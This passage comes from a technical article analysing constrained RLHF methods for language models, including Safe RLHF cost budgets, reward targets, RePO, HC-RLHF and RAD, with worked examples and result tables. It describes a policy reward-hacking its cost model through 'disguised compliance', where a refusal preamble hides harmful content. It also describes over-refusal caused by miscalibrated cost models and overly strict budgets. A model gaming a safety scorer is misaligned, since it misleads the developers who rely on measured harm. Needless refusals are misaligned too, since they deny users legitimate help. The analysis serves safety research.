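where A_i is the advantage for reward i and A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the initial policy. A multiplier rises while its reward is below the target and falls while it is above. μ-PPO passes each multiplier through a sigmoid, so its weight w_i lies between 0 and 1. ξ-PPO uses the tanh function, which gives a weight between −1 and 1. If METEOR is too high for long enough, its weight becomes negative and the policy trains to lower it. The multiplier in Safe RLHF never becomes negative because a cost below the budget needs no correction.

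Moskovitz and colleagues made two practical changes that helped. They used very little momentum in the multiplier's optimiser, because with more momentum the weights stayed high for too long after a reward had reached its target. They also measured the constraints from the rewards of sampled responses instead of the critics' estimates, which were inaccurate early in training.

### What the dialogue experiments found

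μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison gave the baselines a fair chance. PPO and PPO-SAT used the best weights from ten preliminary runs each, the same number of runs that it took to find the proxy points.

All-PPO did worse, probably because its objective raises the same rewards that its constraints limit. Its multipliers also oscillated, as is known to happen in primal-dual PPO.

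The results also depended on where the targets were set. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered both targets by 10%, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. When they raised both by 10%, training pushed the rewards past their useful range, which hurt the evaluation score. A developer therefore has to know the proxy points fairly precisely.

In runs three times the normal length, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO with fixed weights, which had been tuned for the shorter runs. But one of the three long ξ-PPO runs became unstable after about twice the normal length. METEOR fell below its target, and the evaluation score also fell.

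These results depend on a crude evaluation metric. In one sample conversation, a patient complained of a sore throat and a headache. PPO-SAT replied "What is your name? Moth Moth", which scored 0.60. The best reply, from ξ-PPO, asked about the patient's condition and whether they had a fever, and scored only 0.70. The experiments show that multipliers can hold two scores near chosen values and that this keeps a third score high, but not whether people would prefer the resulting dialogue.

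### Finding the targets in one run

Ten preliminary runs and a final run take about 1.4 million training steps. To reduce this number, Moskovitz and colleagues developed NM-PPO, which searches for the targets during a single run of 256,000 steps, twice the normal length. It uses Nelder-Mead, a gradient-free search method that compares results at different points.

With two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of targets, forming a triangle. For each pair, ξ-PPO trains the policy until it reaches the targets, and the evaluation metric scores the result. The search replaces the worst pair by reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two. If the new pair is the best so far, the search moves further in the same direction. If it is poor, the search tries a point closer to the midpoint, and if that is also poor, it shrinks the triangle towards the best pair.

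The choice of starting triangle mattered because random starting pairs often combined a high target for one reward with a low target for the other, a combination the policy could not reach. The published version therefore starts near the initial policy's own scores and spends at most an eighth of the run on any one pair.

NM-PPO reached strong evaluation scores with far less training. Some runs found the global optimum of the fitted surface, while others stopped at a local one. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of reachable targets was small, so the starting triangle may already have contained a reasonable pair of targets.

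They also tried a third reward, BLEU, which measures overlap with the original text. NM-PPO again beat PPO, using a third of the training steps. But BLEU was also one of the six measures in the evaluation metric, so unless they changed the metric for this test, both methods were training on part of the score used to judge them.

### How a reward target differs from a harm budget

A developer can choose a harm budget before training, because it is a decision about how much harm to accept. A proxy point, the value up to which a score is a useful guide to quality, has to be found empirically, which requires some access to true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of all their methods. In their dialogue task, each quality check was an automatic calculation, but for a chat assistant it would require another round of human ratings. A new reward model would probably have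 a different proxy point, so the developer would have to repeat the search.

A reward target also does little to limit harm directly. For a single reward with multiplier μ, the tilted policy with λ = 0 and KL strength 1/μ reaches the target with the least KL divergence. In theory, then, setting a target for one reward only selects a KL strength.

In the three-response example, the optimal policy for a cost budget of zero has an expected reward of 2.30. Setting a reward target of 2.30 instead gives μ ≈ 0.30, which corresponds to a KL strength of about 3.3. The resulting policy refuses 22% of the time, gives cautious help 41% of the time and complies harmfully 37% of the time, with an expected cost of 0.27. The cost budget gives the same reward with 28% harmful compliance, because it distinguishes helpful responses that are harmful from those that are not.

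With several rewards, the multipliers that enforce the targets also set the balance between them, which was the method's original purpose.

### Constrained PPO with a learned reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO as a baseline on a more realistic task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter gold model on human-style preference data and used it to label 30,000 examples. They then trained proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on these labels. The initial policy was Alpaca-7B.

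The constrained baseline minimised KL divergence while holding a single reward at a target. To set the target, Dai, Chen and colleagues ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted where the gold reward began to fall, and chose the most conservative value. They clipped the multiplier to between −1 and 1 instead of using tanh, because tanh had slowed the multiplier's updates too much in their short runs.

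The constraint kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing and response lengths varied unpredictably. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to show when overoptimization begins.

Very different policies can have the same average proxy reward, which is part of the problem. One may give consistently good answers, while another mixes poor answers with a few whose proxy reward is far too high. In theory, minimising the KL divergence selects one of these policies, so the gold reward should eventually stop changing. It kept changing, which suggests that training never settled. Dai, Chen and colleagues note that the Lagrangian approach adds its own instability.

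The way they found the target may have caused a further mismatch. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, a KL penalty raises the proxy score but leaves the gold score unchanged. If this also holds here, a target found without a KL penalty is too low for a run that minimises divergence, so the run would stop before it reached the best gold score.

The test also removed the main appeal of the original method, which uses multipliers to balance several rewards. With only one reward, there is nothing to balance, and choosing the target is nearly the same as choosing a KL strength. The poor result is good evidence against a fixed target for one learned reward, but weaker evidence about balancing several rewards.

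Their own method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. The reward model also learns to predict the next token of the responses in its training data. If the policy writes a token with a predicted probability below 0.0001, BSPO assigns a very low value to the text from that point on. With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward kept rising during training, while most of the baselines overoptimised.

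The baselines included ensembles of four reward models, an approach that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had recommended. One version used the lowest of the four scores as the reward, and the other reduced the average score when the four models disagreed. Neither helps when all four models make the same mistake on unfamiliar text.

Dai, Chen and colleagues also measured how much the proxies' accuracy depended on familiar text. They paired each response from PPO training with one from the initial policy and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. When the training data supported every token in the PPO response, the three proxies agreed with the gold model 72% to 76% of the time. Otherwise, agreement fell to between 58% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of responses with unsupported tokens grew during training, so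 the proxies became less accurate as the policy came to depend on them more.

A separate test used GPT-4o as the judge instead of humans. PPO beat the initial policy on 50.8% of prompts after 79 training steps but only 46.8% after 158, although its proxy reward had continued to rise. BSPO's win rate rose from 57.5% to 61.5%. The test did not include constrained PPO.

### The cost model is also a proxy

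Safe RLHF limits harm as measured by the cost model. A policy can therefore meet its cost limit by becoming safer, or by writing harmful responses that the cost model underrates. The KL-penalised optimum gives more probability to such responses because they combine a high reward with a low measured cost.

The three-response example shows this once it includes the fourth response from the discussion of DPO, a refusal followed by the harmful details. Suppose that the reference policy gives this response 1% of the time. Its true cost is 3, but the cost model is misled by the opening and scores it as −1. The last two columns show the optimal policy for a measured budget of zero at two KL strengths:

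| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Measured cost | True cost | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40% | 0 | −2 | −2 | 11% | 1% |
| Cautious help | 40% | 2 | −1 | −1 | 52% | 31% |
| Open compliance | 19% | 4 | 3 | 3 | 28% | 25% |
| Disguised compliance | 1% | 4 | −1 | 3 | 10% | 42% |

Both policies have an average measured cost of zero, so a developer who looked only at the cost model would think training had succeeded. The true costs are 0.38 at β = 1 and 1.69 at β = 0.5. About two-thirds of the second policy's responses are harmful.

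The cost model's error affects only 1% of the reference policy's responses, so a test on ordinary samples could easily miss it. The error becomes serious because optimisation makes the affected responses more common, and more so when the KL penalty is weaker. The error also lowers the multiplier λ, from 0.51 to 0.47 at β = 1, because the disguised responses appear to bring the average cost down. The lower multiplier reduces the penalty on open compliance as well. The bound that Huang and colleagues derived for imperfect cost models also loosens as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

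A policy can also exploit the scale of the cost score. A cost of −6 corresponds to only about a 0.2% chance that a response is harmful, so lowering it to −12 has almost no real benefit. But when costs are averaged, a response at −12 offsets twice as much measured harm as one at −6. The policy can therefore offset harmful answers by replacing safe, useful answers with even safer refusals. The average cost can thus be a misleading measure of harm even if the cost model ranks every response correctly.

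A cost model that overestimates harm directly causes excessive refusals. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the Safe RLHF cost model heavily penalises harmless responses that contain words such as "lock picking", "dangerous" or "unethical". If such a word wrongly adds 3 to the cost of a useful answer but leaves the score of a refusal unchanged, then with λ = 0.51 and β = 1 the answer becomes 4.6 times less likely relative to the refusal. At λ = 1, it becomes 20 times less likely. A stricter budget raises λ, which makes the same error worse for users with innocent questions.

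*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes the problem to how the cost model is trained. It argues that comparing two harmless responses forces the model to give one of them a higher cost, and that k responses to a prompt produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. The first point is plausible, but the second is doubtful because the published Safe RLHF loss adds both responses' labels to every comparison, so it contains more label terms than comparison terms.

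The evidence that policies exploit cost models is less direct than the evidence that they exploit reward models. Dai, Chen and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy for reward models, but cost models learn from similar comparisons and probably have similar trouble with unfamiliar text. Tran and colleagues found in 2025 that most Safe RLHF models they tested were safer overall but still weak in some categories of harm. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a higher multiplier lowered the learned cost, but GPT-4o mini's ratings hardly changed. Both results are consistent with a gap between measured and actual safety, but each could have other explanations.

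A more direct test would repeat the experiment of Gao and colleagues with costs. A large gold cost model would label the data used to train a smaller proxy. Primal-dual PPO would then hold the proxy cost at the budget while researchers tracked the gold cost throughout training. They would also need to measure refusals on harmless prompts separately, because a policy that refuses everything would have a low gold cost.

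The multiplier offers some protection against overoptimization, because training puts less pressure on the cost model as λ declines. But Safe RLHF does not limit the reward in this way. Combining the two ideas would cap both the reward and the cost, but it would require locating the reward's proxy point.

Statistical guarantees deal with a different problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of meeting its constraint, and proposes a method that meets it with high probability. A related method, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average, which could stop very safe responses from offsetting harmful ones. However, disguised compliance can satisfy either constraint if a learned cost model supplies the scores.

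The problem also extends beyond PPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that aggressive optimisation against an imperfect proxy eventually harms true quality in direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. Avoiding reinforcement learning therefore doesn't make an inaccurate cost model safe to optimise.

### Retraining the scores between rounds

The most direct remedy is to label the latest policy's responses and retrain the scoring models, as Safe RLHF did between its three rounds. Labelling examples of disguised compliance would teach the cost model to recognise it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied how well this works for reward models. It trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label new responses in each round.

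Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round, but for most methods it decreased little after the third. Some remained after four rounds with every method the researchers tried. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data or a sample of fixed size. For a cost model, this would mean keeping the old examples of open compliance when adding the disguised ones.

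Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had already overoptimised in that round. A better cost model may therefore not fix a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one, and a developer may have to go back to an earlier version.

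## What the cost budget controls and how much depends on it

Even with a perfect cost model, the budget would not be a limit on harmful answers, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average cost. In the three-response example, this offset lets the policy meet a budget of zero with 28% harmful compliance.

### Average cost and the rate of harm

Suppose that no response has a cost below −m, and that a share p of responses have costs above zero. The average cost is then higher than −m(1 − p), so meeting a budget b guarantees only that

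p < 1 + b/m.

If the safest responses have a cost of −15, a budget of −3 allows almost 80% of responses to be mildly harmful, and a budget of zero sets no limit on how many can be. To guarantee that fewer than 5% of responses are harmful, the budget would have to be within 5% of the lowest possible cost. The constraint doesn't require trained policies to do better than this worst case, though they usually do much better.

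Under an expected-cost constraint, safe answers can offset harmful ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts at costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, although the second answer is harmful. They also used this constraint to train a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training made the model no safer because it already met the constraint.

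Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, began with a similar model. Their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B had an average cost of about zero, so it would have roughly met a budget of zero with no safety training, even though their cost model rated only 55% of its responses safe.

For the same total cost, limiting the average gives up less reward than setting a separate limit for each prompt. A single multiplier λ weights harm equally across prompts, so the policy accepts harm where it gains the most reward. This is a reason to use the average if costs measure amounts of harm that can be added together, but learned costs mostly measure how confident the cost model is that a response is safe or harmful.

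### λ as the price of a stricter budget

Let V(b) be the best value of the penalised objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, at budget b. It equals the minimum of the dual function, where a small change in λ makes no difference to the value. Changing the budget therefore affects V only through the term λb, which gives

V′(b) = λ.

Tightening the budget by a small amount δ costs about λδ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* accordingly describes λ as a shadow price for harmfulness, the economists' term for what one more unit of a limited resource is worth. The table gives the optimal policy for five budgets in the three-response example, with β = 1:

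| Budget | λ | Refusal | Cautious help | Harmful compliance | Expected reward | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 7% | 41% | 52% | 2.89 | 2.51 |
| 0 | 0.51 | 13% | 59% | 28% | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| −1 | 0.94 | 24% | 70% | 6% | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| −1.5 | 2.01 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| −1.9 | 4.20 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.20 | −0.39 |

Moving the budget from 0 to −1 lowers the objective by about 0.7, which lies between the two multipliers, 0.51 and 0.94. This tradeoff is worthwhile because harmful compliance falls from 28% to 6%, and much of it becomes cautious help. Moving the budget from −1.5 to −1.9 lowers the objective by more, about 1.2, and prevents almost no harm. Harmful compliance is already near zero, so the only way left to lower the average cost is to replace cautious help with refusals.

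As the budget tightens, λ rises at a rate of β/Var(c) per unit, where Var(c) is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt. In the example, this rate is 0.27 at a budget of zero, 0.83 at −1 and 3.8 at −1.5. The variance shrinks as the policy concentrates on its safest responses, so small changes in the budget require large changes in λ. When the budget is loose, λ needs to be chosen carefully because a small error in it changes the harm rate considerably.

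The few published experiments that varied only the budget or margin show the same pattern. In the MoCAN margin experiment, λ rose by about 0.17 per unit of margin at the loose end and 0.9 at the strict end. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, with best-of-20 selection, λ rose by 1.1 per unit as the budget fell from −3.5 to −4, and by 63 per unit as it fell from −4.25 to −4.5.

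*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* tested Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B with budgets of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The trained models met the first three budgets and missed −9 and −12. Each budget had a single run, and the paper reports only whether each model passed, so the misses may have been tiny. Primal-dual training targets the budget itself, so even a run that works as intended can end slightly over it.

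None of these experiments reports reward and human-judged harm at each budget. Safe RLHF lowered its budget from 0 to −3 between rounds but also changed its training data, so its results don't isolate the effect of the budget. Developers still lack the curve that would be most useful to them, which is the rate of harmful answers at each budget.

### What a budget of −3 means

A budget is a number on the cost model's scale, and that scale is partly arbitrary. Doubling every cost leaves the rankings unchanged but makes a budget of −1 only half as strict. The annotators' disagreements fix the scale in principle, through the Bradley-Terry loss, but a network that orders nearly all its training pairs correctly can keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores, so the scale also depends on how long the network trained. A budget of −10 may therefore be stricter in one paper than in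 another.

The zero point of the costs can also shift. Adding an amount f(x) to the cost of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the tilted policy at any λ, but it raises the expected cost by the average of f(x). If that average is 1, a nominal budget of zero acts like a budget of −1, and the correct λ in the example rises from 0.51 to 0.94.

Huang and colleagues avoid this by setting a margin over the reference policy. The equivalent absolute budget is the reference policy's expected cost minus the margin. In the example, the reference policy's expected cost is −0.6, so a budget of zero lets training make the model less safe, raising harmful compliance from 20% to 28%. Requiring the policy to be at least as safe as the reference policy on average means setting the budget to −0.6, which lowers harmful compliance to about 15%.

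Prompt-dependent shifts do not affect a margin, but changes of scale do. The reverse is true of an absolute budget of zero. Only a margin of zero is unaffected by both.

The effect of a budget depends just as much on the mix of prompts. Suppose that half the prompts are harmless and always have a cost of −6, while the other half are copies of the risky prompt in the example. An overall budget of zero then allows the risky prompts an average cost of 6, so it imposes no constraint and the policy complies harmfully with 76% of them. Keeping the risky prompts' average cost at zero requires an overall budget of −3. If users later send nine risky prompts for every harmless one, this policy's average cost rises from −3 to −0.6, although it answers each prompt as before.

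A policy trained with a given λ makes the same trade-off on each prompt regardless of the mix of prompts, so λ transfers to a new mix better than the budget does. But a developer can check a policy only against the budget, and the result is valid only for the prompts used in the check.

### Budgets that cannot be met

No policy in the example can have an average cost below −2, the cost of a refusal. With a budget of −2.5, the measured cost always exceeds the budget by at least 0.5, so each ordinary multiplier update adds at least 0.5α to λ. The dual function has no minimum, and λ grows without limit. The policy approaches constant refusal, which gives up all the reward and still misses the budget.

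A ceiling on λ stops the growth but can hide the problem. With a ceiling of 5, the policy refuses 95% of the time at an average cost of −1.95. A developer who sees λ at its ceiling and the cost slightly over budget might conclude that the run needs more time. Averaging the lowest cost among the stored responses to each prompt gives a rough estimate of the lowest achievable average cost. The true minimum may be lower, but a budget near the estimate may be too strict to meet.

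### Penalising each harmful response

Peng and colleagues respond to safety compensation with Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which gives no credit for costs below zero. Its objective is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · E[ max( c(x, y), 0 ) ].

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* takes the maximum after averaging the costs, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones. RePO prevents this by taking the maximum for each response.

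In the three-response example, a RePO penalty of λ ≈ 1.31 gives 11% refusals, 83% cautious help and 6% harmful compliance. An expected-cost budget of −1 gives the same rate of harmful compliance but an expected reward of 1.64, compared with 1.90 under RePO. The expected-cost budget also gives the policy an incentive to turn cautious help into refusals, which RePO doesn't.

Peng and colleagues prove that if λ can be as large as necessary, the problem is equivalent to requiring c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response. Any harmful response with positive probability makes the average violation positive, and with a large enough λ the penalty outweighs any reward gained. In the example, as λ grows, the solution approaches the policy that SafeDPO also aims for. The ordinary duality argument fails for this stricter problem because Slater's condition may not hold, so Peng and colleagues treat λ as a growing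 penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier. It increases by α times the average violation and never decreases. They also cap λ to keep training manageable, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

The PPO version departs a little further from the formula. It splits each batch by cost, trains on the reward advantage alone for safe responses, and uses (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ) for harmful ones. The cost advantage is the response's cost relative to the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts a cost of 8 and a harmful response has a cost of 5, the penalty term raises that response's probability. This may help the policy move towards safety in stages, but the update is not the gradient of the stated objective.

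The experiments used the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. The table shows average cost, the share of responses with a cost above zero, and the change in average reward from the starting model. The last column gives the share that GPT-4 judged unsafe on a mostly different set of prompts:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Unsafe, cost model | Reward change | Unsafe, GPT-4 |
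|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 56% | – | 76% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9% | −0.71 | 49% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 19% | −0.19 | 41% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 4% | +1.01 | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 58% | – | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23% | −1.20 | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 46% | +2.90 | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 9% | +0.16 | 31% |

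RePO had the lowest rate of harm for both models, and its reward did not fall. SACPO had a higher reward on Llama, but almost half of its responses were unsafe.

RePO also reached a lower average cost than Safe RLHF, so the improvement in the table may not be due to the new penalty. RePO on Llama and Safe RLHF on Alpaca had almost the same average cost, about −12.5, and unsafe share, about 9%. The comparison is loose because they started from different models, but it suggests that a stricter ordinary budget might have achieved much of the gain in safety. The Alpaca baselines were also models that other groups had released, not new runs with matched settings. A fairer test would run Safe RLHF with its budget set to RePO's final average cost and compare the unsafe shares and rewards.

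A per-response rule also depends more on the cost model's zero point. A shift in f(x) that averages out across prompts doesn't affect an expected-cost budget, but it would make RePO penalise safe answers to some prompts and fail to penalise harmful answers to others.

### A confidence bound on held-out data

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* keeps the limit on expected cost and addresses the chance that a trained model misses it. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

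mean(c) + K · sd(c) ≤ b, where K = 4t_B / √B + 2t_n / √n.

The mean and standard deviation come from sampled responses, B is the batch size, and n is the number of held-out samples. The factors t_B and t_n are quantiles of Student's t-distribution for a chosen error probability δ. After training, the method scores n fresh responses and releases the model only if

mean(c) + t_n · sd(c) / √n ≤ b.

Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". (The printed algorithm compares the raw costs with zero instead of b, which would make the test far too lenient for a negative budget.)

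According to the theorem, the probability that the procedure releases a model whose expected cost exceeds b is at most δ. This assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples, and that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the test prompts. The paper warns that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

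The guarantee covers the average score from a learned cost model, not the rate of harm. This cost model is trained only on comparisons, so its zero point has no connection to harm labels. With δ = 0.1, a model over the budget has at most a 10% chance of passing the test, but more than 10% of released models can be over the budget. If training always produced models just over the budget, every released model would violate the limit. A developer who retrains after a failed test needs new held-out data, because repeated attempts on the same data would eventually pass by luck.

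Most of the extra caution comes from training rather than the final test. With a batch of 64 and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.7. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, training must push the average cost about 7 below the budget, while the final test on 4,000 responses requires a gap of only 0.2. HC-RLHF therefore aims for a much stricter target than Safe RLHF with the same nominal budget, which could explain why it met all five budgets the paper tested. The standard deviation also grows when some responses are far safer than average, so the pessimistic constraint may also discourage safety compensation.

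In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a budget of zero and δ = 0.1, every model passed the safety test and none exceeded the budget on a large separate dataset. These results are consistent with the guarantee, but also with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

HC-RLHF earned higher reward than Safe RLHF in the experiments, although such a strict target should lower reward substantially. Among prompts where both methods gave safe responses, HC-RLHF's response had the higher reward 70.2% of the time with Llama-3.2-3B and 92.2% with Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4 compared the Llama models on 100 prompts and preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF for helpfulness by 55 to 30 and for harmlessness by 46 to 29, with ties on the rest. A tighter constraint can't raise the best attainable objective, so something else must have contributed. One possible cause is the optimiser, since HC-RLHF uses REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient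 method that needs no critic, while Safe RLHF normally uses PPO.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, compares costs at every quantile. Let Q_π(q) be the cost that a share q of the policy's responses do not exceed, so Q_π(0.9) is its 90th percentile. The reference policy's costs *dominate* the trained policy's if Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q, which means that the trained policy is at least as safe at every point of the distribution. RAD does not impose this directly. It requires

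∫ w(q) · max( Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ,

where κ is the required improvement and the weights w(q) integrate to one. With a weighted average of the costs as the measure of risk, the trained policy's risk is then at most the reference policy's risk minus κ, plus a correction for any quantiles that became worse. The full guarantee holds only if that correction is zero.

With equal weights, the constraint is looser than requiring the expected cost to fall by κ, because RAD counts only the improvements, while the fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations. Suppose the reference policy's costs are −5 half the time and 5 the other half. A policy with costs of −30 and 6 improves the first half by 25, which averages to 12.5 overall, so it satisfies κ = 10 even though the harmful half has become worse. Smoothing aside, the constraint does nothing to repair that half,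 because a quantile that gets worse contributes zero.

The useful part of RAD is the weighting. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) puts all the weight on the worst responses, which are the worst 10% in these experiments. In the three-response example, those responses have an average cost of 3 under a budget of zero, and still 1.4 under a budget of −1. RAD's training rule samples responses and credits each one for every quantile its cost does not exceed, in proportion to that quantile's weight. With CVaR weights, all responses below the 90th percentile get the same credit, so making a safe response even safer earns nothing more. To obtain usable gradients, RAD smooths the comparison of quantiles with a technique from optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

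Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10 and several weightings, and gave Safe RLHF a budget of −10, which was equivalent because the reference policy's average cost was about zero. They measured safety with the cost model on BeaverTails prompts. GPT-4o mini then judged which response was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training. Averages over three seeds were:

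| RAD weighting | Safe responses | HarmBench wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF | Reward against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% | Similar |
| Around the 90th percentile | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% | Lower |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% | Lower |
| Linear, 2q | 94% | 34% / 37% / 29% | Lower |
| Power, 3q² | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% | Similar |
| Exponential | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% | Similar |
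| Wang, a weighting from insurance pricing | 96% | 25% / 50% / 26% | Similar |

Safe RLHF gave unsafe responses 7% of the time. Equal weighting brought no improvement, as the theory suggests. The CVaR model reduced the average cost by about 8% less than Safe RLHF did, but only 3% of its responses were unsafe. This is the clearest published evidence that lowering the average cost and lowering the rate of harm are different goals.

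The power and exponential weightings look like the best compromise, since they improved safety without an obvious loss of reward. The HarmBench differences are less certain because several win and loss rates varied by 6 to 13 points between seeds, although the power weighting's lead was fairly steady. RAD also replaced PPO with REINFORCE, so the weighting was not the only change. Like HC-RLHF, RAD used a cost model trained with the plain comparison loss, so "safe" in the table means a cost below zero, where the zero point was not set using harm labels.

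### Choosing a budget

A developer would do better to start from a tolerable rate of harmful responses than from a cost. This requires calibrating the cost scores against human judgements. People label a few hundred responses to realistic deployment prompts as harmful or harmless, and a logistic curve fitted to those labels converts each score into an estimated probability of harm. The sample should include responses from both safety-trained models and the reference policy, because the scores have to be meaningful for both.

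*Certifiable Safe RLHF* shows how badly an unchecked cost threshold of zero can fail. The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. The researchers were promoting a rival cost model, and Peng and colleagues found that the released Safe RLHF cost model classified 91% of a Safe RLHF model's responses to other prompts as safe. The gap may reflect the prompts or how the two groups set up the scoring. Either way, a developer can't assume that zero separates safe from harmful responses in a new setting.

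Using the calibration, the developer can sweep λ over stored samples, as in MoCAN, and record the expected cost, estimated rate of harm, expected reward and share of refusals at each value. The right λ is the lowest one that brings the estimated rate of harm down to the target, and the expected cost at that λ becomes the budget. If the rate of harm has levelled off while refusals keep rising, the budget is already too strict. If no λ reaches the target, the developer needs safer samples or a different constraint, such as a penalty on each harmful response.

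After training, people should label fresh responses to held-out prompts, because the cost model may have become less accurate on the new policy's text. If 8 of 400 responses are harmful, the estimated rate is 2%, and the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3.6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires about 300 responses with none harmful. Measuring unnecessary refusals requires a separate set of harmless prompts. If the model fails either check, the developer can adjust λ and train again, but the next test requires new prompts.

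## Compute cost and head-to-head results

When a trained model fails its safety check, most of these methods need another training run to correct λ. The total compute needed to meet a safety budget therefore depends on the compute per run and the number of runs. In the table, the memory column covers policy training only, and "scorers" means the reward and cost models.

| Method | Models in memory | Models trained | Policy training | Responses sampled | Work for a new budget |
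|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual PPO | 6 | 5 (two scorers, two critics, policy) | One PPO run | Two per prompt on every pass | One PPO run |
| Constrained DPO | 2, plus the cost model between rounds | 3 (two scorers, policy) | 15 rounds of DPO | 60,000 | Further rounds of DPO |
| MoCAN | 2 | 3 (two scorers, policy) | One DPO run | 128,000 | Search for λ, one DPO run |
| PECAN | 2 | 3 (helpful, safe and final policies) | Three DPO runs | Reference responses, as for MoCAN | Search for λ, one DPO run |
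| Stepwise alignment | 2 | 2 (helpful and final policies) | Two DPO runs | None | Second DPO run |
| Stepwise alignment with merging | 2 | 2 (helpful and cautious policies) | Two DPO runs | Only to measure the merged models | New merge, no training |
| Primal-dual DPO, fixed λ | 2 | 2 (helpful and final policies) | Two DPO runs | None | Second DPO run |
| SafeDPO | 2 | 1 (policy) | One DPO run | None | New labels, one DPO run |
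| LARA, best-of-20 | 3, when answering users | 2 (scorers) | None | 40,000, then 20 per user prompt | Search for λ |

MoCAN probably samples about as much text as primal-dual PPO. On 27,000 prompts, roughly the size of the PKU-SafeRLHF training set in several of these studies, PPO with two responses per prompt and three passes would generate 162,000 responses. MoCAN saves time because its reference policy never changes, so many machines can generate the responses at once before training begins. PPO has to generate new responses throughout training because each batch soon goes out of date.

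Constrained DPO samples less than MoCAN but trains more. If each of its 15 rounds makes one pass over its 15,000 pairs, it processes 225,000 pairs, about three times as many as MoCAN in three passes over its own data. A developer could get some use from the extra training by saving the policy from every round, since each policy has a measured cost and might suit a different budget.

LARA moves computation from training to inference. Best-of-20 selection generates 19 more responses to each user prompt than answering once would. After about 6,700 prompts, it has generated as much extra text as MoCAN's whole search, and two models must also score every response. This suits a small deployment or a budget that changes often, but not a busy public assistant.

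The table counts the scorers as newly trained models, although many experiments used the ones Dai and colleagues released. A developer who defines harm differently has to train new ones, in which case MoCAN requires training as many models as PECAN. SafeDPO, primal-dual DPO with a fixed λ, and the two stepwise methods train no scorers, but checking whether any of them meets a budget still requires a cost model or human labels.

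Changing only the multiplier update has almost no effect on compute. In its language-model experiment, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* adds one stored gradient for λ to ordinary primal-dual PPO. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* lists the burden of tuning dual variables as a drawback of Lagrangian methods, but updating λ takes little compute because it is a single number and training already computes the cost scores used in the update. Tuning uses substantial compute when a run has to be repeated because its settings worked badly, and that paper's fixed penalty also took several trials to choose.

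### Memory and GPU hours

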